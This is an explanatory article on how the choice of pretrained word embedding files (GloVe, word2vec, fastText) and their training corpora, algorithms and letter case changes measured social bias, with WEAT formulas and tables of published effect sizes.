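# How the choice of pretrained word embeddings changes findings about social bias

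## What word embeddings are and how bias is measured in them

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program learns the vectors from a large body of text, the corpus, by tracking which words occur near each other, so that words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Research groups at Google, Stanford and Facebook have published ready-made, or pretrained, vectors, often for a million words or more, and both computer scientists and social scientists use them to study stereotypes. If the vector for *nurse* is closer to *woman* than to *man*, they take the difference to reflect how people write about nurses and women.

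Many published findings about social bias in word embeddings are based on a single downloaded file of pretrained vectors. These files differ in the algorithm and text used to train them and in how many numbers represent each word. A stereotype that is strong in one file can be weak or absent in another, so anyone who reports or relies on such a finding has reason to ask how much of it depends on the choice of file.

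The models discussed here are static, meaning that each word has one fixed vector. Contextual models such as BERT, which compute a new vector for a word in every sentence, have replaced static vectors in many applications. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) released a new set of static vectors trained on recent text and named three remaining uses for them: languages and settings with few resources, systems with limited computing power, and work where people need to interpret the model. Bias research belongs to the last group. A word's single vector summarizes every use of that word in the corpus, which makes it convenient for studying the corpus as a whole.

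### From neighbouring words to vectors

To build word embeddings, a program first makes a table of how often each word in the vocabulary occurs within a few words of every other word. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) shows how ratios between these counts reflect differences in meaning, using *ice* and *steam* in a corpus of 6 billion tokens (running words). *Solid* was 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*, while *gas* was about twelve times as likely to occur near *steam*. The ratios were close to 1 for *water*, which is related to both, and *fashion*, which is related to neither. Each row of the full table would have hundreds of thousands of cells, most of them empty, so the algorithm replaces it with a short vector, commonly of 50 to 300 numbers. The length of this vector is the model's dimensionality.

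Three algorithms produced most of the published files. GloVe works on the finished table. It searches for vectors such that, for any two words *i* and *j*,

(vector of *i*) · (context vector of *j*) + two correction terms ≈ log(count of *i* with *j*)

and it gives rare pairs less say in the result: a pair that occurs once carries about 3% of the weight of a pair that occurs a hundred times or more.

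The word2vec algorithm slides a window along the text and learns by prediction, without building a table of word co-occurrences. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two variants. CBOW averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the middle word, and skip-gram uses the middle word to predict its neighbours. A follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), sped up training by discarding many occurrences of very frequent words and by using negative sampling, in which the model only has to distinguish a true neighbour from a few randomly drawn words.

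FastText adds word fragments to skip-gram. In *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) cut each word into overlapping strings of three to six letters, learned a vector for each string, and represented the word as the sum of those vectors and a vector for the whole word. *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017) has a variant that adds the average of the fragment vectors to the word's own vector. Both versions can share information between a rare word and better-known words with similar spelling, and Bojanowski's can also build a vector for a word that never occurred in the corpus. A side effect for bias research is that a model with fragments pulls *Latisha* and *Tanisha*, two names from a standard test list, together to some degree because they share the ending *-isha*, whatever the surrounding text was like.

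The three algorithms are more alike than their descriptions suggest. Pennington and colleagues showed that if one groups identical word pairs, the training goal of skip-gram is also a sum over the table of counts, but it penalizes errors differently and gives different weights to frequent and rare pairs. The weights matter most where counts are low, and many bias tests represent social groups with personal names, which are often rare.

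### Cosine similarity and the association score

Nearly all bias measures start from cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out their lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1, with 0 for vectors at right angles. A high value means that two words occur in similar surroundings, not necessarily together. Synonyms that never share a sentence still get similar vectors, as Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, an introduction for social psychologists.

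Researchers disagree about whether a measure of bias should ignore vector length, as cosine similarity does. According to *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019), the squared length of a word's vector increases linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency, so cosine discards information the model has learned. In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) defend cosine on practical grounds, because applications such as document clustering use it directly and because it gives every word equal weight when a researcher averages over a list. Most bias studies use cosine.

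A single cosine says little, because most words have several meanings. Researchers therefore compare a word *w* with two lists of attribute words, A and B, for instance pleasant and unpleasant words, and take the difference of the averages:

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

This is the word's association score. A positive value means that the word lies closer to list A.

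### WEAT, its effect size and its permutation test

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, compares the association scores of two lists of target words, X and Y, of equal size. The targets might be European American and African American first names, with pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes. The test statistic is the difference between the two sums:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

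The number that papers usually quote is the effect size, which divides the difference between the averages by the standard deviation of the scores of all target words together:

d = [average of s(x, A, B) over X − average of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y

*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves that d always lies between −2 and +2. The standard deviation is calculated over both lists together, so it can never be less than half the difference between their means. This limit holds if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by n, the number of words in the two lists combined. Some papers, such as *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), use the sample standard deviation, which is calculated by dividing by n − 1. With eight words in each list, this lowers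 the maximum to about 1.94 and shrinks every effect size in the same proportion. Anyone comparing a published value with a new one needs to know which divisor each used.

Papers often describe d as a version of Cohen's d, an effect size used in psychology, and borrow its labels of small (0.2), medium (0.5) and large (0.8). But the usual Cohen's d divides by the spread within the groups and has no upper limit, whereas WEAT's d cannot exceed 2. A WEAT value of 1.8 corresponds to a difference of about four within-group standard deviations, and all larger differences fall between 1.8 and 2.

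The permutation test measures how easily chance could produce the result. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal lists in every possible way, and computes S for each split. The one-sided p-value is the share of splits with a larger S than the original split. Two lists of eight words allow 12,870 splits. The text of the 2017 paper that introduced WEAT describes shuffling the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the target words, and later papers reproduce the formula.

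This p-value measures how often other ways of dividing the same names between the two lists would produce a difference at least as large in the same embedding file. It doesn't show whether the result would hold in a second file. It also doesn't measure anything about people, because the embeddings are built from pooled text, in which differences between individual writers can't be observed.

### Scores for single words: SC-WEAT and bias axes

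Many studies want a score for one word at a time, say for each of fifty occupations. The single-category version of the test, SC-WEAT, keeps the word's association score and divides it by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the attribute words:

SC-WEAT(w, A, B) = s(w, A, B) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B

In SC-WEAT, the standard deviation in the denominator is calculated across the attribute words, so the permutation test shuffles the attribute lists. Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020) added this step in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*. Because WEAT has a different denominator, a value of 1.2 on one test is not equivalent to 1.2 on the other. In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) require at least eight words in each attribute list so that the list represents its concept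 adequately.

Toney-Wails and Caliskan also used the score to check the method against human judgement, by correlating the computed pleasantness of 399 ordinary words with people's ratings. Across seven English models, built with four algorithms, the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.88. This is good evidence that word vectors capture evaluations such as the pleasantness of *loyalty* or the unpleasantness of *hatred*. The evidence does not necessarily extend to social groups, because in the same study gender stereotypes varied across seven languages while the evaluations of ordinary words were consistent.

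The other common approach draws a bias axis through the vector space. The researcher averages the vectors of, for example, *woman*, *she* and *daughter*, does the same for *man*, *he* and *son*, and subtracts one average from the other. What the two lists share, chiefly that they refer to people, cancels out, and the remainder is a direction from male to female. A word's score is its cosine with that direction:

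projection(w) = cos(w, average of A − average of B)

One study that Durrheim and colleagues review placed music genres on such axes in a model trained on Google News. Opera and jazz fell towards the rich end of a rich–poor axis, and bluegrass and rap towards the poor end. On a race axis, jazz and rap fell towards *black*, and opera and bluegrass towards *white*.

The axis and the association score are close relatives. If one scales every attribute vector to length 1 before averaging, then, as Schröder and colleagues show in their 2024 paper,

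s(w, A, B) = projection(w) × length of (average of A − average of B)

The two measures therefore rank all words identically within one model, but they can disagree when models are compared, because the second factor depends on how far apart each model places its male and female words. If a model places the two lists close together, every association score is small, whatever the stereotype.

Some researchers instead compute the axis as the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation) of several word-pair differences. This method can give wrong results when the differences vary most along a direction unrelated to the group contrast. Schröder and colleagues construct an example where this happens, and a word equally close to both groups receives the highest possible bias score while a word closer to one group receives a score of zero.

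### The 2017 study and its second model

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced WEAT in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They tested whether text alone contains the associations that psychologists find with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times how fast people sort words into paired categories. They took word lists from published IAT studies and first names from a field experiment in which employers received identical résumés under different names. They used the largest GloVe file then available, which has 300-dimensional vectors for 2.2 million case-sensitive tokens and was trained on 840 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a repeated public download of web pages.

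All ten tests came out in the direction of the human results. The authors then repeated them with a word2vec model that Google had trained on about 100 billion tokens of news. Five of the ten pairs of effect sizes look like this:

| Target words | Attribute words | GloVe, Common Crawl | word2vec, Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.58 |
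| Male / female names | Career / family | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21 | −0.08 |

Caliskan and colleagues call the second set of results substantially similar to the first. That is fair for direction and significance, since nine of the ten tests stayed significant at the 5% level, but it overstates the similarity in effect size. The racial association fell by more than half, and the preference for young people's names disappeared (p = 0.57). Caliskan and colleagues attribute these changes to the news corpus being smaller and the names being rarer in it, which makes the counts noisier. This is plausible, because the results for common words barely changed. But the two models differ in both algorithm and training text, and some word lists changed slightly because words were missing, so the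 comparison cannot show which difference caused the changes.

The single-word scores were more reliable. In the GloVe file, the association of 50 occupation words with female terms correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015. The occupation scores from the two models correlated with each other at 0.88.

### A smaller gap with a larger effect size

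The effect sizes in the table above do not support the conclusion that the word2vec model is slightly more biased about careers than the GloVe model. A small example with invented numbers shows why. Each model has two target words in the first list and two in the contrasted list, and the entries are association scores.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First target list | 0.06 and 0.02 | 0.015 and 0.013 |
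| Contrasted list | 0.00 and −0.04 | 0.001 and −0.001 |
| Gap between the averages | 0.06 | 0.014 |
| Standard deviation of all four scores (dividing by n) | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Effect size d | 1.66 | 1.98 |

The gap in model A is more than four times as wide, yet model B has the larger effect size. For lists of equal size the two quantities stand in a simple relation:

d = gap / √(variance inside the lists + gap² / 4)

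In model B, the two words in each list have almost the same score. The variance within the lists is therefore close to zero, and d is near its maximum of 2 even if the gap between the lists' mean scores is small. In model A, the scores within each list vary more, which lowers d. The permutation test doesn't distinguish the models, because the real split is the most extreme of the six possible splits in both.

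"More biased" can therefore mean that the lists are further apart, which the gap measures in units of cosine, or that they separate more cleanly, which the effect size measures. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* describes the extreme case, in which each target list has only one word. There is then no variation within either list, so the effect size is 2 or −2 for any two words whose scores differ, however slightly.

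The gap alone is not enough to compare models, because its scale depends on how far apart each model places the attribute lists. Schröder and colleagues point out that the association score of a single word is zero exactly when the word is equally close to both attribute lists, but its largest possible value changes from model to model. The effect size, they note, has the same range in every model, but it can be zero even when individual words lean strongly one way, if the leanings balance out across the two target lists. Adding the same amount to every target word's score also leaves the effect size unchanged. If every score in model A rose by 0.1, all four words would lean heavily towards attribute list A, but d would still be 1.66. It is therefore safer to compare models using the gap, the spread and the effect size together.

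### From a score to a culture

Researchers are interested in these numbers mostly for what they might reveal about people. A corpus is the work of very many writers, and stereotypes are beliefs that members of a society share. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) regard a society's language as a way to measure such beliefs directly. They found consistent gender stereotypes in conversations, books, films and television for children and adults. Durrheim and colleagues add that embeddings can pick up associations that hardly anyone states outright, because the vectors reflect all the contexts of a word, not only explicit statements about it.

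Agreement with facts outside the text strengthens the case. The occupation figures from 2017 are the best-known example. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026), which dates from 2019 but was posted later, relates the gender bias of individual adjectives to American statistics on pay, degrees and political office. Adjectives whose bias was associated with a smaller pay gap were more positive and suggested more control than those whose bias was associated with a larger one. A similar comparison for a gap in physical activity found no significant difference.

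Caliskan and colleagues found in 2022 that 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words in the 2014 GloVe embeddings are closer to male than to female terms, and they concluded that ordinary English treats men as the default. The share falls to 55% among the 100,000 most frequent words. They repeated the analysis with a fastText model and saw a similar, slightly weaker pattern, so their claim has more support than one based on a single set of embeddings.

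A bias score may not accurately reflect the culture, because it also depends on which pages were collected, how they were cleaned, and how much weight the algorithm gave rare word pairs. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the 2016 draft of the WEAT paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan acknowledged that web corpora represent no particular population and that theirs might be disproportionately American. Nobody can fully retrace how the data for the 2014 GloVe files were collected because, as Carlson and colleagues acknowledge, the exact data and preprocessing were not carefully documented.

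One test on one file can establish the associations in that file, and those are what matter if a company builds a product on, for example, the Common Crawl vectors. A claim about a culture needs more evidence. The culture stays the same when a researcher switches files, so if the result changes, at least part of it came from the text selection, the algorithm or noise. For example, in one file, young people's names such as *Tiffany* and *Brad* are clearly more strongly associated with pleasant words than old people's names such as *Gertrude* and *Mortimer*. In the other file they are not, and researchers can't tell from either file whether the difference comes from American attitudes to age, the habits of news writers, or how rarely people with names like Mortimer appear in the news.

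## Stating the claim and choosing models that can test it

Suppose a researcher finds in one set of pretrained embeddings that women's names lie closer to family words than men's names do. She could report that the association exists, that it has a certain size, that it is stronger in web text than in news, or that it is stronger for White names than for Asian names. These claims need different evidence, and a second model that is suitable for testing one may be useless for testing another.

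### Four kinds of claim

The easiest claim to test is one about direction, that one list of words lies closer to an attribute than another list does, because any model that contains enough of the words will do. Agreement between two models is stronger evidence if they differ in both algorithm and training text, since a quirk of one algorithm or one text can't then explain both results. But if two such models disagree, either difference could be the cause. To explain a disagreement, such as the age association that disappeared in the second model of the 2017 WEAT study, a researcher needs another model that differs from the first in only one respect.

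Claims about the size of a bias transfer poorly between models, because the similarity gap and the WEAT effect size both depend on how a model's vectors are spaced. An effect size of 1.4 in one model is therefore no reason to expect 1.4 in an unrelated model. A fair test keeps the word lists identical and changes one property of the model.

A claim can rank words or corpora. "*Nurse* leans further towards female terms than *teacher*" ranks two words inside one model. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so differences in scale between models do little harm, and a researcher can test the claim by correlating the ranks of a fixed list of words in two models. "Tweets contain more gender bias than news" ranks two corpora, and scale matters much more. The two models need the same algorithm, dimensionality and treatment of capital letters, because a difference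 in any of these could also explain the result. GloVe vectors from Twitter and word2vec vectors from Google News cannot support such a claim, since they differ in algorithm as well as corpus. Two GloVe files of equal dimensionality come closer to supporting it, and a second pair built with another algorithm would show whether the order of the corpora depends on GloVe.

A moderation effect is a difference between two gaps. With average association scores for four lists of names, it is

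moderation = (White women − White men) − (Asian women − Asian men)

If the gender gap is 0.04 for White names and 0.01 for Asian names, the moderation effect is 0.03. A second model might show a gap of 0.04 for both groups. Women's names would still lean towards family words in both, so the claim about direction would hold, but there would be no moderation effect. A model can also produce a moderation effect only because Asian names are rare in its training text, since rare names have noisy vectors and noise can shrink a gap. A fair test needs a model that includes every name on all four lists and was trained on text where those names are reasonably frequent.

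### Claims about a file and claims about a community

Each of these claims can be about the embeddings as an engineering tool or about the people whose language they were trained on. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, call the two kinds of work downstream-centered and corpus-centered. In downstream-centered work, the vectors are a component of another system, and the source of the training text matters only if it affects performance. In corpus-centered work, researchers study the text itself, using the vectors to learn which words its writers associate with each other.

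A claim about one file of pretrained embeddings does not need to be confirmed on another file. Researchers can test it better by trying other word lists for the same groups and by examining how the product that uses the embeddings behaves. A second file becomes relevant when the product's developers consider switching to it.

Testing a claim about a community requires a second sample of that community's language. Antoniak and Mimno worked with small collections that have identifiable authors, such as the opinions of two American appeals courts, but the large pretrained files do not have identifiable authors. If a result from Google News does not appear in the Twitter vectors, it may have been an artefact, or journalists and Twitter users may write differently. The two files should agree if the claim is about English speakers in general, but a claim about journalism implies nothing about Twitter,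 so a fair test of it would use other news text. The researcher has to name the community before seeing the second result, because afterwards it is easy to narrow the claim until it fits.

### The common English files

The table lists the seven older English files that bias studies use most often, followed by the two sets of GloVe vectors that Stanford added in 2025.

| File | Algorithm | Corpus | Tokens | Vocabulary | Dimensions | Letter case |
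|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec Google News | CBOW | Part of Google News | about 100 billion | 3 million words and phrases | 300 | Capitals kept |
| GloVe 6B | GloVe | Wikipedia 2014 and Gigaword 5 (newswire) | 6 billion | 400,000 | 50, 100, 200, 300 | Lower case |
| GloVe Twitter 27B | GloVe | 2 billion tweets | 27 billion | 1.2 million | 25, 50, 100, 200 | Lower case |
| GloVe 42B | GloVe | Common Crawl | 42 billion | 1.9 million | 300 | Lower case |
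| GloVe 840B | GloVe | Common Crawl | 840 billion | 2.2 million | 300 | Capitals kept |
| fastText Crawl | CBOW, with or without word fragments | Common Crawl, May 2017 | 600 billion | 2 million | 300 | Capitals kept |
| fastText Wiki-News | CBOW, with or without word fragments | Wikipedia 2017, UMBC web text, statmt.org news | 16 billion | 1 million | 300 | Capitals kept |
| GloVe 2024 Wiki-Giga | GloVe | Wikipedia 2024 and Gigaword 5 | 11.9 billion | 1.29 million | 50, 100, 200, 300 | Lower case |
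| GloVe 2024 Dolma | GloVe | Web pages, Reddit, books | 220 billion | 1.2 million | 300 | Lower case |

The GloVe entries come from the Stanford download page of Pennington and colleagues. The fastText entries come from fastText's *English word vectors* page and the paper behind it, *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*. The paper gives 630 billion words for the crawl, slightly more than the fastText page, and lists Gigaword among the sources of the smaller corpus. The three sources listed on the fastText page total 16.6 billion words, and adding Gigaword would bring the total to 19.9 billion, so the released file probably leaves Gigaword out.

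Among the older files, only GloVe 6B and GloVe Twitter come in several dimensionalities. Both GloVe Common Crawl files contain only 300-dimensional vectors, so researchers cannot use them as released to test whether a result from web text depends on vector length.

Some entries must be inferred or found in other sources. The Google *word2vec* page gives neither the letter case nor the variant of word2vec used for the news vectors. Its sample output has separate entries for *Yangtze_River* and *Yangtze_river*, so the file must keep capitals. Cultural Cartography, a project that redistributes the vectors, quotes a message from Tomas Mikolov, the lead developer of word2vec, saying that the training used the CBOW variant. He also posted a command with a window of five words and a minimum count of ten. A name could therefore enter the vocabulary after occurring only ten times in 100 billion words,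 so its presence in the file doesn't guarantee a reliable vector.

Research papers often describe these files wrongly, so an exact file name is more useful than a description. Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, compared all seven older files but labelled the Google News vectors skip-gram when they are CBOW. He also gave the Wiki-News file 2 million words, twice the publisher's number. These errors don't affect his scores, but a reader who trusted the label could attribute a CBOW result to skip-gram. Rozado's 2019 preprint gives the download address of every file, and the addresses show that he used the fastText versions with word fragments.

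The name "fastText" is also ambiguous, because it covers three families of English vectors. Besides the files in the table, fastText's *Word vectors for 157 languages* includes an English model trained with CBOW on Common Crawl and Wikipedia, and its *Wiki word vectors* includes one trained with skip-gram on Wikipedia alone. Two studies that report using "pretrained fastText vectors" may therefore have used vectors with different corpora and training methods.

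### How GloVe 42B and GloVe 840B differ

Stanford's 42B and 840B files differ in letter case as well as corpus size, though their names indicate only the size. The larger corpus has twenty times as many tokens, which should help with rare names. Stanford lower-cased the text for the 42B file but kept capitals for the 840B file. *Building a Web-Scale Dependency-Parsed Corpus from CommonCrawl* (2017) describes the same difference and adds that the Stanford group split both texts into tokens with the same program. The group cautioned in 2014 that results from the 840B vectors are not directly comparable with the others because of the capitals.

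Lower-casing merges words that differ only in their first letter. The 42B file has one vector for *mark*, which stands for the man's name, the stain, the school grade and the old German currency. The 840B file has separate vectors for *Mark* and *mark*. When the program merges two words, it adds up their counts, so the merged word's neighbours are a weighted average:

P(neighbour | merged word) = share of name × P(neighbour | name) + share of ordinary word × P(neighbour | ordinary word)

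Suppose 30% of uses of *grace* are the woman's name, and *heaven* occurs near 0.1% of uses of the name and 1% of uses of the ordinary noun. *Heaven* then occurs near 0.73% of uses of the merged word, so the merged word's contexts resemble the noun's far more than the name's.

Lower-casing merges names with ordinary words, which can skew a bias test in one direction. *Grace*, *Hope* and *Joy* are women's names with pleasant ordinary meanings, while the men's names *Mark*, *Bill* and *Frank* have fairly neutral ones. In a lower-cased file, these women's names can look more pleasant than the men's even if people write about women and men in the same way. Lower-casing also affects group labels, since it merges *Polish* with the verb *polish*, and attribute words, since it merges the pleasant word *joy* with the name.

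Keeping capitals solves only part of the problem. *Hope* also begins sentences and appears in headlines, so its vector in the 840B file still partly reflects the ordinary word. Capitals also use up vocabulary, since *Happy*, *happy* and *HAPPY* can each take one of the 2.2 million entries. The 840B file may therefore contain no more distinct words than the 42B file, which has 1.9 million entries. *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, ConceptNet's tutorial on bias in word vectors, says the 840B vectors need significant post-processing before they improve on the 42B vectors.

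A researcher who gets different results from the two files can remove every name that is also an ordinary word and repeat the test in both. If the difference shrinks a lot, letter case probably caused much of it. If it remains, she should look at the attribute words, the amount of text and the selection of pages. Pennington and colleagues give no crawl dates for either file, so it is unclear how much text they share.

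Repackaged copies can lose the distinction between capitalized and lower-case words. Wolfram, a software company, distributes both files and states on its page for *GloVe 300-Dimensional Word Vectors Trained on Common Crawl 840B* that token case is ignored. If the software lower-cases what the user types, a request for *Mark* returns the vector for *mark*, and the name can't be looked up separately from the common word. Users can quickly check for this by looking up both spellings and comparing the vectors. The number of entries also helps to identify a copy: 2,196,016 for the 840B file, 1,917,495 for Wolfram's 42B version, and 1,193,513 for the Twitter vectors in *Twitter pre-trained word vectors* (2019). Stanford corrected the character encoding of its largest file in October 2015, so an older copy may lack usable entries for names with accents.

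### Common Crawl is a series of corpora

Two models described as "trained on Common Crawl" can have been trained on quite different text, because whoever trains each model chooses which crawls (Common Crawl's downloads of the web) to use, which pages count as English, and what text to discard as junk.

The fastText team used the crawl of May 2017. They kept documents that looked like English of decent quality and removed duplicate sentences, which they found improved the vectors considerably. *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages* (2018) starts from the same crawl, about 24 terabytes of raw text, but detects the language of each line separately because some pages mix languages. The description "fastText, Common Crawl, May 2017" therefore fits two different corpora. The GloVe files date from 2014 and contain no later text. A GloVe file can be identified by its token count, so *Attesting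 Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) gives enough information when it describes the GloVe model of the 2017 WEAT study only by its 840 billion words.

Switching from fastText Crawl to GloVe 840B changes the algorithm, but also the dates of the web pages, how they were filtered, how duplicates were handled, and the tokenizer. If thousands of sites carry the same news agency story about a man named Mortimer, that story can dominate the vector for his name unless the copies are removed. Because the models differ in so many ways, their agreement on the direction of an association is good evidence for it. If they disagree, any of these differences could be responsible, so the comparison alone can't establish that the algorithm is the cause.

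### The GloVe vectors of 2024

The 2024 vectors of Carlson and colleagues allow several comparisons that the older files do not. Unlike the 2014 release, they come with a record of their training texts and settings. One set uses Wikipedia as of July 2024 and Gigaword, a collection of English newswire from 1994 to 2010. The other uses part of Dolma, a collection assembled for training language models. This part has roughly 220 billion tokens: 87 billion from Common Crawl, 60 billion from C4 (a filtered version of Common Crawl), 69 billion from Reddit and 2 billion from Project Gutenberg books. The Dolma text runs to 2023, except for C4, which ends in 2019.

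At 300 dimensions, both sets have the same context window, learning rate and number of passes through the data, but different training text. They are the best-documented ready-made pair for testing how the text affects a GloVe result, though they also differ in how Carlson and colleagues chose the vocabulary. The Dolma file is lower-cased and almost a third of its text is from Reddit, so among the older files, GloVe 42B is a closer match to it than GloVe 840B is.

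Comparing GloVe 6B with the 2024 Wiki-Giga vectors is a weaker test of whether stereotypes have changed in ten years than it seems. Wikipedia had roughly doubled in size since 2014, so Carlson and colleagues included Gigaword twice to restore the balance. Newswire from before 2011 therefore makes up about 74% of the new corpus, much the same share as in the old one. If a bias score stays the same, the most likely reason is that most of the text is the same. A change in the score is more informative, because it would have to come from the Wikipedia quarter of the text or from the new preparation.

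The second copy of Gigaword also doubles rare names' counts from that corpus without adding any information about them. A word needs 20 occurrences to enter the new vocabulary, so a name that appears ten times in Gigaword and never in Wikipedia would qualify. GloVe also gives such a name's word pairs more weight than it would with a single copy, although the evidence is no better.

The Wiki-Giga files come in four dimensionalities, but in the published settings only the 200- and 300-dimensional sets differ in dimensionality alone. Carlson and colleagues trained those two for 100 passes and the 50- and 100-dimensional sets for 50, and they used a different learning rate and random seed for the 50-dimensional set.

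The new vocabulary includes terms such as *nonbinary*, *latinx* and *bipoc*, which are missing from GloVe 6B, the older set of vectors trained on Wikipedia and Gigaword. Researchers can now study the groups these terms name, but they cannot include GloVe 6B in those studies because a word without a vector has no score.

Carlson and colleagues compared the new vectors' similarity scores with human judgements and found that opposites score as too similar in the Dolma vectors. The ten largest errors on one standard test were all pairs such as *agree* and *argue*. The correlation with human ratings on that test was 0.27, compared with 0.37 for the 300-dimensional 2014 Wikipedia and Gigaword vectors. Bias tests depend on opposites such as pleasant and unpleasant, so a small measured bias in the Dolma vectors could come from attribute lists that lie too close together. It would therefore be poor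 evidence that recent web users are less prejudiced. Comparing the distance between the attribute lists in both models would show whether this has happened.

### From word lists to pairs of models

The researcher first fixes the word lists, before computing any scores. Adjusting them after seeing the first model's results gives that model an unfair advantage. The simplest safeguard is to copy lists from an earlier study, but names need cleaning. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) removed names such as *May* and *Virginia*, whose vectors mostly reflect a month and a state. They trained a classifier to tell names from other frequent words and dropped the 20% of names that looked least like names. They report that the 2017 WEAT study dropped the 20% with the lowest average similarity to the other names.

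Both rules use the vectors, so they can delete different names in different models. *Grace* might pass in GloVe 840B and fail in GloVe 42B, and the two models would then be tested on different names. It is safer to run the rule in every model and remove a name from all of them if it fails in any. Word frequency offers another check when a file keeps capitals. The fastText files list words from most to least frequent, so if *grace* comes before *Grace*, the ordinary noun is more common than the name, and the vector for *grace* in a lower-cased model will mostly reflect the noun. Swinger and colleagues used the same comparison in reverse, discarding the lower-case word *john* because *John* is more frequent.

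The next step is to count the missing words in every list, separately for each model. The capitalization has to match the file, so GloVe 42B needs *mark* and GloVe 840B needs *Mark*. If a program searches a lower-cased file for capitalized names, it will report them all as missing, which is easy to notice. A more serious problem is software that substitutes a vector for a missing word, because the error can go unnoticed. Wolfram's copies return a vector of zeros for an unknown word. The cosine with such a vector is undefined, and software that replaces it with 0 pulls the average towards zero. If six of eight names have an association score of 0.08 and two are missing, the average falls to 0.06. Some fastText models instead build a vector for an unknown name from its spelling, so the name seems present although the training text never contained it.

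The main comparison then uses only words that all the models contain. WEAT needs target lists of equal size, so dropping a name from one list means dropping one from the other. The missing names are rarely split evenly between the lists. Small vocabularies such as GloVe 6B's omit the rarest names first, and in American text these will often be the names of minorities. The remaining words may test only the most common African American names, which is a narrower claim than the original. Repeating the test on each model with all the words it contains shows how much the restriction matters. If the shared list becomes very short, dropping the model with the smallest vocabulary is better than dropping most of the names.

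The last step is to choose pairs of models that differ in as few respects as possible. These are the most useful pairs among the files described above.

| Pair | Main difference | Other known differences |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe 2024 Wiki-Giga, 200 and 300 dimensions | Dimensionality | None in the published settings |
| fastText Crawl, with and without word fragments | Word fragments | None on the download page |
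| GloVe 2024 Wiki-Giga and Dolma, 300 dimensions | Text | Choice of vocabulary |
| fastText Crawl and fastText Wiki-News | Text | Amount of text, size of vocabulary |
| GloVe 6B and GloVe 2024 Wiki-Giga, 300 dimensions | Age of the Wikipedia text | Second copy of Gigaword, larger vocabulary |
| GloVe 42B and GloVe 840B | Amount of web text | Letter case, possibly selection of pages |
| fastText Crawl and GloVe 840B | Algorithm | Crawl date, filtering, duplicates, splitting into tokens |

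The last pair is a demanding and useful test of a claim about direction, while the pairs near the top are better for testing a claim about size. No pair isolates the choice between GloVe, CBOW and skip-gram, because no two of these files were produced by different algorithms from the same text. Measuring the algorithm's effect requires training several models on one corpus with different algorithms.

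## Changing the algorithm or the training text one at a time

In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) trained several algorithms on the same text, English Wikipedia, to see how much a bias result depends on the algorithm. They then kept one algorithm, GloVe, and changed the text. They ran the ten tests of the 2017 WEAT study on each model. The table gives the effect sizes, with "n.s." for those not significant at the 5% level. The GloVe model trained on Wikipedia belongs to both comparisons.

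| Test | CBOW, Wikipedia | fastText, Wikipedia | GloVe, Wikipedia | GloVe, Common Crawl | GloVe, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.20 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Instruments / weapons, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| European American / African American names, pleasant / unpleasant (first test) | −0.28 n.s. | −0.09 n.s. | 1.16 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
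| The same (second test) | −0.35 n.s. | −0.17 n.s. | 1.36 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| The same (third test) | −0.36 n.s. | −0.18 n.s. | 1.40 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Male / female names, career / family | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics / arts, male / female terms | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.1 | −0.2 n.s. |
| Science / arts, male / female terms | 0.39 n.s. | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.3 | 0.6 n.s. |
| Physical / mental illness, long-term / short-term | 1.55 | 1.72 | 1.35 | 1.4 | 0.7 n.s. |
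| Young / old people's names, pleasant / unpleasant | 0.09 n.s. | −0.61 n.s. | 1.17 | 1.3 | 0.8 n.s. |

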